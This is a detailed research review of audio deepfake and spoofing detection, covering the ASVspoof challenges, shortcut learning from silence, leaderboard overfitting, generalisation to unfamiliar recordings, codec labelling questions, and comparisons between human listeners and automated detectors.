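An attacker needs only a recording of the customer and a loudspeaker to carry out a replay attack. The detector has to pick up traces of the loudspeaker, the room or the extra microphone. If the attacker could feed a perfect digital copy straight into the system, no detector could tell it from the original.

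The genuine clips in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* were phrases that volunteers had recorded on Android phones. Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues considered the variety of the replays the main difficulty. Teams could train on replays made with three combinations of room, loudspeaker and microphone, and could add ten more from the development set. The evaluation set had 110 combinations. Only 20 of the 49 entries beat the baseline. When the organisers trained the baseline without the development recordings, its EER rose from 24.8% to 30.6%, so the extra variety helped.

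After the 2017 challenge, other researchers noticed that some of the genuine files contained stretches of digital silence, where every sample was zero. Playing such a file through a loudspeaker and recording it again turns the zeros into faint noise, so a detector could label any file with a run of zeros as genuine without learning anything about replay. Delgado, Todisco and colleagues say in *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0* that this affected few files but could still have influenced the results. They released a corrected version of the dataset in 2018.

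In *Voice biometric system security*, Chettri found that cues like these could be used to manipulate a detector's classifications on the 2017 data. Chettri also built a detector about as good as the 2017 winner and found that it relied heavily on the first few milliseconds of a recording, often before anyone has started to speak.

### 2019: neural synthesis and simulated rooms

The 2019 round added neural systems such as WaveNet. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) used six attacks in the training data and 13 in the evaluation set, only two of which had also appeared in training. The winning entry combined seven neural networks and had an EER of 0.2%.

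According to Nautsch and colleagues, the top five entries did about as well on completely new attacks as on familiar ones. They did worse on attacks that shared one component with a familiar system, mostly because of A17, a voice conversion system. The organisers ranked entries by the tandem cost, which also counts the speaker verification system's mistakes. A cost of 1 means that the detector doesn't help.

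| Entry | Cost over all attacks | Cost on A17 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Second place | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Third place | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| A perfect detector | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The winner had practically solved A17, but the second and third entries had not, despite their respectable overall costs. Nautsch and colleagues point out that even the winner's cost on A17 was more than six times its overall cost. However, nearly all of that A17 cost came from the verification system's own mistakes, so a perfect detector would have barely reduced it.

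For the replay task, the organisers simulated the rooms and loudspeakers on a computer, which let them vary one factor at a time. They also slipped in some real replays, recorded in three rooms, and left them out of the ranking. These are the EERs on both kinds:

| Detector | Simulated replay | Real replay |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.4% | 30.7% |
| Best single detector | 0.5% | 19.7% |
| Second-placed entry | 0.5% | 20.0% |
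| Better baseline | 11.0% | 12.7% |

The baseline beat every leading entry on real recordings, although it had performed very poorly on the simulated ones. Only the real recordings contained background noise, which probably explains part of the gap. The simulated data may also have contained a cue unrelated to replay. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) describes an experiment that removed the silence (runs of exact zeros at the start of a file) from both training and test recordings, after which some detectors did poorly. The paper concludes that many detectors trained on these data could succeed by using the silence instead of recognising replay.

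### 2021: phone lines and real rooms

In 2021 the organisers released no new training data, so teams had to train on the clean 2019 recordings. Their detectors were then tested under conditions that those recordings didn't contain.

For the telephone task, the organisers sent genuine and synthetic clips through internet calls and, in one condition, from a mobile phone over the public telephone network. The synthetic clips came from the same 13 attacks as in the 2019 evaluation set. The best EER was 1.3%, so the phone lines did little harm overall. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ASVspoof 2021: Towards Spoofed and Deepfake Speech Detection in the Wild*, found that calls to Singapore were no harder for detectors than calls within a local network, but that connections carrying only the lower frequencies were harder than wideband ones. One voice conversion attack, A18, was already difficult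 in clean audio, with a median tandem cost of about 0.4 among the top ten entries, and the cost rose above 0.8 over the public telephone network. The overall EER doesn't show this weakness, which would matter to a bank whose customers call from ordinary phones.

The replay task moved from simulated rooms to nine real ones, and the best EER was 24.3%. Replays were harder to detect when the attacker used a good microphone and loudspeaker and recorded the victim from close by. The test was still partly artificial, because the "genuine" speech also came from a high-quality loudspeaker standing in for a person.

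The organisers then simulated the same rooms and tested the entries on the result. The entries did worse than they had in the real rooms, even though the teams had trained on simulations, so success on one simulation did not carry over to another. Four of the top ten entries had costs above 0.99, which made them practically useless.

### The 2021 deepfake task

The deepfake task was about audio posted online. Its final test differed from the training data in three ways:

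- **Compression.** The organisers compressed clips as MP3, M4A or Ogg files, at high and low quality, and some clips twice in different formats.
- **Attacks.** More than 100 systems produced the fakes.
- **Source collections.** Besides the 2019 evaluation data, the test included genuine and synthetic clips from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020. These were competitions for developers of voice conversion, and their speech came from different speakers and recording projects.

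For six weeks, teams could submit scores up to three times a day and see their EER on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard used a "progress set", a smaller collection whose labels the teams never saw. Teams then had four days to submit one final set of scores for the evaluation set. *ASVspoof 2021: accelerating progress in spoofed and deepfake speech detection* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best EER on the progress set fell from 11.6% to 0.10% over the six weeks, while the best on the evaluation set was 15.6%.

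The progress set contained only clips from the 2019 collection. To find out what had gone wrong, Liu and colleagues recalculated the EERs using genuine and synthetic clips from different sources, with all the compression formats mixed together:

| Genuine clips from | Fakes from | Winning entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| 2018 challenge | All sources | 23.4% | 34.4% |
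| 2020 challenge | All sources | 17.0% | 31.5% |
| 2019 collection | All sources | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 2019 collection | 2018 and 2020 challenges | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 2019 collection | 2019 collection | 0.3% | 6.2% |

The EER jumped when the genuine clips came from outside the 2019 collection, because the detectors gave unfamiliar genuine speech much lower scores, which overlapped with the scores of fakes. With genuine clips from the 2019 collection, the EER stayed below 1% even on the new fakes, so the new fakes weren't the problem. Compression can't be the main cause either, since the last row includes every compression format and the winner's EER there was only 0.3%.

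These detectors may have learned to recognise the 2019 collection's genuine speech and to give everything else a low score. Such a detector would catch many new fakes, but it would also reject genuine speech that differed from the collection's. The results therefore don't show that the detectors were good at recognising new fakes.

### What the leaderboard did

The best result on a leaderboard looks better than it is, even if nobody does anything wrong. Suppose a team submits three versions of its detector every day for 42 days, for a total of 126. Every version has a true EER of 5%, but the measured EER varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The lowest of the 126 measured EERs will be about 3.7% on average, and the team will pick that version. Its EER on new clips of the same kind will be about 5%.

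In the deepfake task, the detectors were overfitted much more to the 2019 collection than to the particular clips in the progress set. The evaluation set included clips from that collection that weren't in the progress set, and the winner's EER on those was only 0.3%. Yamagishi and colleagues interpret the rise in EER from 0.10% on the progress set to 15.6% on the evaluation set as a sign of overfitting to the progress set. Chance and repeated tuning probably made the progress results look slightly better, but they can't account for a rise that large.

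The leaderboard's larger effect was to reward work that didn't improve results on the evaluation set. Scores improved quickly in the last nine days as teams hurried to meet the deadline, but all of these gains were measured on the 2019 collection. Teams therefore couldn't tell from their scores that their detectors would reject genuine speech from elsewhere. In the telephone task, where the leaderboard and evaluation data came from the same collection, most entries did only slightly worse on the evaluation set.

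If the organisers had put some clips from a new source in the progress set, teams would have tuned their detectors to that source as well. The separate evaluation set protected the result because it allowed only a single submission and used sources unknown to the teams. If the challenge had ended with the leaderboard, the published EER would have been 0.10%.

### Silence as a shortcut

A detector learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the labels in its training data but has little to do with whether speech is synthetic. In the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, that feature was silence. The people who read the sentences usually paused before speaking, and the recordings include the pause. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim such pauses from their training data, so their synthetic speech starts almost at once. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive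 Silence Trimming?*, measured a median of 0.77 seconds of silence at the start of genuine evaluation clips and 0.05 seconds at the start of fakes.

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small network using only the length of each clip's opening silence. Its EER was 15.1% on the 2019 evaluation set, 17.4% on the 2021 deepfake progress set and 19.9% on the telephone one. A phone line can badly distort a voice while hardly changing the length of a pause, so the good results in the telephone task may come partly from this cue.

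Silence also helps to explain the trouble with new sources. Liu and colleagues took the share of each uncompressed clip that contained no speech and used it as if it were a detector's score:

| Clips to separate | EER |
|---|---|
| Genuine 2019 collection and all fakes | 10.4% |
| Genuine 2018 challenge and all fakes | 44.2% |
| Genuine 2020 challenge and all fakes | 51.1% |
| Genuine 2019 collection and *genuine* 2018 challenge | 11.9% |

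The last row compares two collections of real speech, and silence separates them almost as well as it separates real speech from fake. A detector that had learned to associate long pauses with real speech would therefore reject many of the real speakers in the 2018 challenge.

These figures show that detectors could have used the cue, but not that they did. Müller and colleagues tested this by trimming the silence from the start and end of the evaluation clips. The EER of one detector, a recurrent network, rose from 7% to 35%. Part of that rise could have come from training the detector only on untrimmed clips. But when they trained the same design on trimmed clips, its EER was still 27%, so without the silence it learned little that worked on new attacks.

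Newer detectors depend on silence less, though they still use it. Elabid and Arar trained small classifiers on the output of WavLM, a pretrained speech encoder that they left unchanged. These are the EERs for one of its layers:

| Training clips | Test clips | 2019 evaluation set | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.4% | 16.9% |
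| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

Trimming everything made the result on the 2019 set four times worse and the result on In-the-Wild, the clips of public figures found online, slightly better. In-the-Wild doesn't have the same pattern of silence. Its fakes actually tend to start with more silence than its genuine clips, and a classifier that used only silence did no better there than guessing. Someone choosing between these two detectors by their 2019 EER would pick the one that does worse on the public figures. (The improvement is uncertain. In six comparisons it ranged from 2.0 to 4.4 points, and only three were statistically significant after allowing for the choice of speakers.)

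### The hidden subsets

The 2021 organisers had heard about the problem with silence, so they included some evaluation clips from which a program had cut everything that wasn't speech, even pauses within sentences. Teams scored these clips without knowing they were different, and the results didn't count towards the ranking.

The top ten entries did much worse on clips with the silence cut out, in both the telephone and deepfake tasks. Their performance fell more for text-to-speech than for voice conversion, which fits the explanation that they had relied on the length of the silence. Voice conversion keeps the pauses of the original recording, so the length of the silence was never much help in detecting it.

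Entries in the replay task also did worse without the pauses. Playing a recording through a loudspeaker doesn't change how long its pauses are, so the clue must have been in their sound, such as an echo or a hum. Liu and colleagues consider such evidence legitimate, because real rooms and microphones leave traces in quiet moments. They object only to the length of the silence, which is an accident of how the collection was assembled. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) similarly reports that the proportion of silence mattered for detecting text-to-speech, while the content of the silence mattered for detecting voice conversion.

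The hidden subsets can't separate the effect of a pause's length from the effect of its sound, because cutting out a pause removes both. The cuts also shorten clips and leave abrupt joins in genuine speech, which a detector might mistake for signs of synthesis. The extra errors are therefore an upper limit on how much of the detectors' accuracy came from the length of silence, and the true amount could be much smaller.

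Removing silence from the training data is only a partial remedy. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, detectors retrained without silence recovered on familiar attacks but still struggled with unfamiliar ones, a weakness that their earlier reliance on silence had hidden.

Within two years of the ASVspoof 2021 challenge, researchers using pretrained encoders had reduced the equal error rate on its deepfake evaluation set to 2.9%. This result is only partly comparable with the challenge entries, because the test recordings were the same but the encoders had learned from outside speech that the challenge rules prohibited.

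In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) built a detector on XLS-R and trained it on the 2019 data and extra fakes of their own. They distorted the training clips at random so that the detector would rely less on any one recording condition. Its EER was 0.9% on the deepfake evaluation set but 6.1% on the hidden subset, and 3.7% and 8.1% on the telephone task. The hidden deepfake clips all came from the 2019 collection, which had been easy for the 2021 entries, so they would probably have been the easier test with their pauses left in.

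## ASVspoof 5 and tests on unfamiliar recordings

The 2015 and 2019 rounds, and much of the 2021 round, took their genuine speech from about 100 people recorded in studio conditions. ASVspoof 5, which 53 teams entered, took its genuine speech from almost 2,000 volunteers who had recorded audiobooks, each using their own microphone in their own room.

The organisers also made the fakes harder to detect. According to Wang and colleagues, the people who built the attacks for the development and evaluation sets could test their clones on trial detectors and adjust their systems in response. Seven of the 16 unfamiliar attacks in the evaluation set added filters designed to mislead detectors or speaker verification systems. These filters generally raised error rates, but by much less in the open version of the challenge.

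The organisers compressed only the evaluation clips, using methods including MP3, several telephone formats and Encodec, a neural codec. They also cut the silence from the start and end of these clips, so detectors could no longer use its length as a shortcut.

| Detector | Version | EER | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (baseline) | Closed | 36.0% | 0.83 |
| AASIST (baseline) | Closed | 29.1% | 0.71 |
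| T32 (best entry) | Closed | 8.6% | 0.24 |
| T45 (best entry) | Open | 2.6% | 0.075 |

Both baselines had done well in earlier rounds. Most of the leading open entries used pretrained encoders, which the closed version prohibited. The encoders helped most where the closed entries performed poorly. On clips compressed with Encodec, the best closed entry had a minimum detection cost of 0.35 (lower is better) and the next best had 0.55, while the top three open entries were all below 0.2.

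### Why the oldest method was the hardest to detect

In the closed version, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, which joins pieces of real recordings and had already defeated detectors in 2015. Two of the newest voice-cloning systems were the easiest. In the open version, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was a ready-made copy of YourTTS, a voice-cloning system from 2022.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may come from the training data. All eight attacks in the training set were neural text-to-speech systems, so a detector could do well in training by learning the traces that neural networks leave in a waveform. MaryTTS leaves none, because each piece of its output is a real recording and only the joins are artificial. The development set included a similar system, but teams in the closed version could use that set only to check their detectors.

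Teams in the open version used encoders that had already processed large amounts of genuine speech, which may have helped them detect unnatural joins even without labelled examples. They could also train on outside fakes, and MaryTTS examples had been public since the 2015 round. The published results can't show which advantage mattered more.

### The leading entries on other collections

After the challenge, Wang and colleagues invited the teams behind the top five open entries to run their detectors on other collections. Four accepted (the winner, T45, is not among them). Each detector scored 3,000 genuine clips and 3,000 fakes per collection. These are the EERs:

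| Collection | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

The best entry in 2019 had an EER of 0.2% on that year's attacks, yet these newer detectors had EERs of 16% to 27% on a sample of the same collection. The recordings were unfamiliar to the newer detectors, though no harder than before. No detector did best on every collection. T43 had the lowest error on In-the-Wild and the highest on the 2019 collection.

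Müller, Czempin and colleagues assembled In-the-Wild in 2022 to test whether detectors worked outside the laboratory. It contains genuine and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians, gathered from social networks and video platforms. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) counts 19,963 genuine clips and 11,816 fake ones. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that Müller's team found that detectors with 99% accuracy on ASVspoof data could have EERs above 50% on other recordings, which is worse than guessing.

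A later collection, Deepfake-Eval-2024, contains material that circulated in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* that the area under the ROC curve for freely available detectors fell by about 48% on this audio. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, so a detector with a near-perfect score would do little better than chance after such a drop. The best of eight commercial detectors had an area of 0.93 and an accuracy of 89%.

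Systems that combine detection with speaker verification also perform worse on unfamiliar recordings. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a system that had a cost of 0.04 on recordings from the same collection as its training data and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5.

### Mixing training sets

An obvious remedy is to train on several collections at once. Wang and colleagues tried this with the training sets from 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5, alone and in every combination, and tested each version on 14 collections. The table gives EERs for five of the seven versions on some of the collections, with the averages over all 14:

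| Tested on | 2019 only | ASVspoof 5 only | 2015 and 5 | 2019 and 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 10.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 4.6% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| DFADD | 15.9% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Codecfake | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Average of all 14 | 17.0% | 11.7% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 11.7% |

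No mixture of training sets did well on every test. Adding both older sets to ASVspoof 5 cut the EER on the 2021 deepfake task from 5.2% to 1.8%, but raised it from 1.5% to 5.4% on DFADD, a collection of fakes from diffusion and flow-matching systems. On Codecfake, whose fakes come from systems built on neural codecs, every version had an EER above 21%. On average, the version trained on all three sets did no better than the one trained on ASVspoof 5 alone.

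Lopez and colleagues had the same problem. Detectors trained only on ASVspoof 5 reached an EER as low as 3.6% on its evaluation set, but when ASVspoof 5 clips were mixed with the other training data, the EER was between 10% and 13%. They got a better compromise by leaving those clips out and guiding the detector's training with a second detector trained only on ASVspoof 5. The resulting detector had an EER of 4.5% on ASVspoof 5 and 3.2% on In-the-Wild, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 it still misclassified almost 10% of the In-the-Wild clips.

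### Newer voices, phones, loudspeakers and languages

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained a detector on Mandarin speech and on clones from three systems. Its EER was 0.8% on new speakers cloned by the same three systems and 24.8% on a test with eight other text-to-speech systems. The second test had only 326 clips, so its EER could be off by several percentage points. Most of its fakes came from closed systems or ones available only as demonstrations, and these clips may also differ from the training recordings in format and sound quality.

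The same detector had EERs of only 3.5% on the ASVspoof 2021 telephone task and 4.6% on the deepfake task, even though the language, speakers and synthesis systems were new to it. A detector can therefore sometimes recognise speech from an unfamiliar synthesis system, though the systems in the 2021 data are older and their speech is probably easier to recognise.

Singh and colleagues generated 4,000 clips with each of three recent systems and tested three published detector designs on them. These are the EERs:

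| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-based | 27.2% | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| XLS-R with layer selection | 7.1% | 17.6% | 27.1% |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 9.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% |

The Whisper-based detector was the worst of the three on Dia2 and Maya1 but the best on MeloTTS. Singh and colleagues say little about the genuine clips. If they used the same ones for all three speech systems, the change in ranking must come from the fakes. The researchers work for UncovAI, which sells a detector, and claim near-perfect results for their own product on all three systems.

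The most detailed breakdown by recording condition also comes from a developer. Selvarajan and colleagues tested Neural Defend's own ARCAS 290M on ten public benchmarks. The company reports these EERs:

| Recordings | EER |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5, uncompressed | 0.05% |
| ASVspoof 5, 2G/3G telephone compression | 0.13% |
| ASVspoof 5, MP3 followed by Encodec | 0.35% |
| EchoFake, original clips | 0.15% |
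| EchoFake, re-recorded from a loudspeaker | 16.3% |
| ML-ITW, social media in 14 languages | 11.1% |
| ML-ITW, Spanish only | 2.4% |
| ML-ITW, Portuguese only | 28.7% |

By these figures, telephone compression barely affected detection, but playing a fake through a loudspeaker and recording it again made it much harder to detect. In EchoFake, a replayed recording keeps its original label, so a real voice played through a loudspeaker still counts as genuine. ARCAS caught 99.8% of fakes before replay but only 57.6% after it, while still accepting more than 99% of the replayed genuine speech. If the father played the voicemail aloud and recorded it with a second phone to check it, the new recording could hide evidence that the voice was fake.

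A different threshold wouldn't have caught many of the fakes that ARCAS missed on social media, because their median score was 0.007 on a scale from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake). ARCAS still did much better than the eleven academic detectors that ML-ITW's creators tested, which had EERs of 40% to 50%.

Evidence is mixed on how well detectors work when the language changes. Hong and colleagues' detector performed well when the language changed from Mandarin to English. HQ-MPSD, a collection of partly fake recordings, gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same kind of audiobook speech and the same synthesis system in eight languages. A detector trained on English had an EER of 0.3% on the English recordings and 27% to 36% on those in the other seven languages.

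### Separating the causes

When a detector does worse on a new collection, the synthesis systems, the genuine speech and the channel have usually all changed. Some experiments come close to changing only one of these at a time.

King considers unseen methods of generating speech the hardest problem in detection, even when those methods don't produce good speech. ShiftySpeech, a collection built to study such changes, supports the idea that the synthesis system matters by itself. Its creators trained one detector design on fakes from different vocoders. The average EER was 9% when the training fakes came from HiFi-GAN and 32% when they came from WaveGlow.

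ShiftySpeech also shows how the source of the genuine speech affects detection, because it includes recordings from several sources put through the same 12 vocoders. According to Selvarajan and colleagues, ARCAS had an EER of 0.4% on audiobooks, 0.3% on podcasts and 5.4% on YouTube clips. Genuine YouTube clips caused 646 of its 690 false alarms. Those clips are noisier and have already been compressed, so part of this effect comes from the channel.

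Lopez and colleagues investigated why one of their detectors had an EER of 2.1% on In-the-Wild but 19.3% on ASVspoof 5. It caught nearly all of the ASVspoof 5 fakes, whatever the attack, but rejected too much of the genuine speech. They blame compression, which was extreme in some cases, but their later experiments only partly support that explanation. Training on ASVspoof 5's own clips lowered the EER to 7.7%. Adding clips compressed with Encodec to the training data made almost no further difference (7.6%), while adding noise, echoes and random distortions lowered it to 3.6%. The unfamiliar voices and recording conditions therefore seem to have mattered more than the neural codec.

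The best evidence on the effect of the channel alone comes from adding noise or replay to the same clips. In Hong and colleagues' study, background noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech raised the EER from 0.8% to 16.2%. Retraining the detector on distorted clips lowered it to 2.6%. Developers can prepare for this kind of noise by simulating it, but they can't simulate a synthesis system that doesn't exist yet.

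### Has scale solved the problem?

Some recent detectors have very low error rates on collections that earlier detectors handled poorly. In *DetectZoo*, Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) tested detectors from the AntiDeepfake family, which are large pretrained models trained further on 74,000 hours of speech. One of them had an EER of 1.6% on a sample of 1,000 In-the-Wild clips.

The Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on open data had a pooled EER of 1.5% on the 14 collections of the Speech DF Arena leaderboard. This is also a developer's result, but it is worth taking seriously because the best mixture in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which also used 14 collections, had a pooled EER of 12.7%.

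These results could mean that large models trained on varied data have learned features common to synthetic speech. They could also mean that the old tests have become familiar. A detector can benefit from familiarity without training on the test clips themselves. The 2015, 2019 and 2021 rounds of ASVspoof all use speech from the VCTK collection, so a detector trained on one round has already been trained on the recording conditions of the others. Lopez and colleagues trained on the 2019 data and reached an EER of 2.1% on the 2021 telephone task. The four ASVspoof 5 entries, whose main training data came from audiobooks, had EERs of 13% to 26% on a sample from the same task.

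Developers can also adapt to a test by using it to choose between versions of a detector. Lopez and colleagues kept In-the-Wild out of their training data but picked one configuration for further work partly because it did well on it. If many groups do the same, the detectors they publish will tend to suit In-the-Wild.

The AntiDeepfake detectors did worse on Fake-or-Real, another old collection. One had an EER of 1.6% on In-the-Wild and 7.2% on Fake-or-Real, and a second had EERs of 4.8% and 11.8%. An AntiDeepfake detector also missed more than half of the fakes in the Podonos benchmark, although it might have caught more with a different threshold.

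Varied training data help. On ML-ITW, the same detector design had an EER of 49% when trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data and 28% when trained on SpoofCeleb, a collection based on recordings of celebrities. Neural Defend's results suggest that a commercial detector can achieve much lower error rates, at least on clean files. But the company's description of ARCAS doesn't list its training data, so outsiders can't check whether it achieved 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 because it works well on unfamiliar recordings or because it had trained on some of that collection, which anyone can download. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even challenge organisers find it increasingly difficult to avoid overlap between training and test data.

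The Podonos benchmark, where ARCAS also came first, is better evidence because its labels are private. The strongest test would use voices, recordings and synthesis systems that appeared only after training had finished.

### When genuine speech goes through a neural codec

Some teams in ASVspoof 5 questioned what counts as a fake. When a neural codec decodes a recording, a network generates a new waveform, much as a vocoder does in a text-to-speech system. If the daughter leaves her father a real voicemail through an app that uses such a codec, she chooses and speaks every word, but a neural network produces the sound he hears.

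In ASVspoof 5, a recording is fake only if it came from text-to-speech or voice conversion, so genuine speech compressed with Encodec still counts as genuine. The CodecFake+ collection includes real recordings that its creators put through 31 neural codecs and labelled as fake. Most of the fakes in ShiftySpeech are also real recordings put through a vocoder, and Lopez and colleagues made extra training fakes the same way. This method produces many examples with little effort, but it teaches a detector to treat the traces of a neural decoder as proof of a fake.

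The choice of label can greatly change a detector's results. About 14% of the genuine clips in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set went through Encodec, alone or after MP3 compression. ASVspoof labels these clips as genuine, so a detector that flagged all of them and made no other mistakes would have a false alarm rate of about 14%. If the organisers had labelled them as fake, the same detector would have had a perfect score.

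ARCAS did well under both definitions. It accepted 99.7% of the genuine ASVspoof 5 clips compressed with Encodec, but flagged every CodecFake+ clip from 28 of the 31 codecs. These results don't necessarily conflict, since different codecs may leave different traces. However, a detector that had learned how each collection labels its clips would produce the same results.

PartialEdit, a collection of real sentences that each have one word replaced by software, raises a similar doubt. ARCAS caught 31% to 37% of these edits when the rest of the recording was untouched, and 100% when the whole file had also gone through the editing program's codec. The collection has no unedited recordings that went through the codec, so it can't show whether ARCAS would flag those too.

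Wang and colleagues conclude that vocoder traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake, and add that neural noise removal could cause the same confusion between real and fake speech. They think the definition of a fake needs to evolve. For fraud, the useful distinction is whether the person spoke those words, so a test should include genuine speech that has been through neural codecs and noise removal, and report the false alarm rate for that speech separately.

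## Comparing listeners with detectors

Researchers usually report accuracy or d′ for listeners and the equal error rate (EER) for detectors. If the scores for real and fake recordings follow bell curves of equal width, the formula given earlier converts one measure into the other:

EER = Φ(−d′/2)

The players in the 2026 listening game had a pooled d′ of 0.92, which corresponds to an EER of about 32%. A detector with an EER of 5% has a d′ of about 3.3. Neither measure depends on the observer's threshold for calling speech fake, so a listener's suspicion or a detector's badly set threshold doesn't affect the comparison.

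The conversion is inaccurate when the two curves have different widths. Suppose a listener's impressions vary twice as much for fakes as for real clips, and their true EER is 16%. If they call only 2% of real clips fake, their d′ is 2.5 and the formula gives an EER of 11%. If they call half of the real clips fake, their d′ is 1.5 and the formula gives 23%. Pooling the players' answers also tends to lower d′, so 32% probably overstates the error rate of a typical player.

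### Listeners in an imaginary call centre

In the paper on the ASVspoof 2019 database, Wang and colleagues describe a listening test that used clips from the detectors' evaluation set. They asked 1,145 people to imagine working in a bank's call centre and to rate each voice from 1 (certainly a machine) to 10 (certainly a person). The instructions warned that calling almost everything artificial would bring complaints from real customers. About 28% of the clips were fake.

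The researchers drew a detection error trade-off (DET) curve for each of the 13 attacks by moving a cut-off along the rating scale. The curves pool all listeners' ratings, and one listener may give a 6 where another would give an 8, so the curves probably understate how well a typical listener can tell AI-generated speech from real speech.

The table compares the listeners with the two baseline detectors on four attacks:

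| Attack | Listeners | Baseline EERs |
|---|---|---|
| A10 | Barely told it from real speech | 15.2% and 19.0% |
| A11 (A10 with a simpler final stage) | Detected it much more easily | 0.1% and 0.1% |
| A13 | Detected it easily | 26.2% and 9.6% |
| A17 | Detected it easily | 19.6% and 7.7% |

A13 and A17 fooled the baselines much more than they fooled people. Wang and colleagues say that A10 fooled both, but the baselines had a far higher d′ than listeners did. The baselines' EERs on A10 correspond to a d′ of about 2. Listeners gave about 1,200 ratings of A10 and 27,000 of real speech, and the difference between the two had a p-value of 0.012, which implies a d′ below 0.1.

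The best detector in the 2019 challenge did better still. Its EER over all 13 attacks was 0.2%, so even if every fake it missed had come from A10, it would have missed only about 3% of that attack's clips.

### The detectors in the listening games

Some of that advantage may have come from silence, which made many fakes in the 2019 data easy to spot. Müller and colleagues report that in their 2021 game, a detector that could use this cue reached 95% accuracy, compared with 80% for people. They then trimmed the silence from the start and end of the clips and used another detector, RawNet2, which did about as well as the players. The change of detector may explain part of the drop from 95%. Both RawNet2 and the players were right only about 50% to 60% of the time on A10 and on A12, an attack based on WaveNet.

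RawNet2 also had an advantage over the players, because the researchers kept updating its threshold using everyone's rounds, while each player could learn only from their own.

In the 2026 game, Müller and Choong ran their own detector on the clips that players heard. It was right 94.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.2 if the two kinds of error were equally common. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on clips from language models that work on audio codes and 84.7% on clips from diffusion systems. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that accuracy stayed above 94.5% "across all conditions".

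Müller and Choong also write that detectors beat people by more than 20 points in both games, and they give the 2021 detector's accuracy as 95.5%. That figure seems to come from the detector that could use silence as a shortcut. Without the shortcut, the 2021 detector and the listeners were about equally accurate.

They suggest sending clips to people when the detector is uncertain. But players caught only 65.9% of the fakes from audio-code language models, the detector's weakest category, so people may not help much there. The released data include the player's and the detector's verdicts for every round, so this could be tested directly.

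### Different mistakes, or different thresholds?

Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, compared people and detectors clip by clip. They had 1,212 Americans judge 20 clips each, and took the majority verdict of three listeners on every clip. They also trained four detector designs separately on each of three collections and averaged the results:

| Collection | Single listeners | Majority of three | Detectors |
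|---|---|---|---|
| WaveFake | 65% | 70% | 74% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 71% | 76% | 78% |
| FakeAVCeleb | 81% | 86% | 74% |

Warren and colleagues conclude that people tend to miss fakes, while detectors tend to raise false alarms. On the ASVspoof clips, the listeners missed 33% of fakes and labeled 15% of real speech as fake, while the detectors missed 16% of fakes and labeled 28% of real speech as fake. These rates give almost the same d′, 1.51 for the listeners and 1.56 for the detectors, so most of the contrast is a difference in criterion. If the detectors' threshold were set to label only 15% of real speech as fake, the detectors would miss about 31% of fakes, close to the listeners' 33%.

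People and detectors did fail on different clips, though. These are the counts for the ASVspoof collection, where half of the clips were fake:

| Listeners' verdict | Detectors' verdict | Fake clips | Real clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | Fake | 977 | 108 |
| Fake | Real | 170 | 140 |
| Real | Fake | 447 | 375 |
| Real | Real | 106 | 1,077 |

When listeners and detectors agreed, they were right about 90% of the time. They disagreed on a third of the clips, and on those each was right about half the time. A bank could take a disagreement as a reason to check a call some other way, but it would learn little from the disagreement about whether the call was fake.

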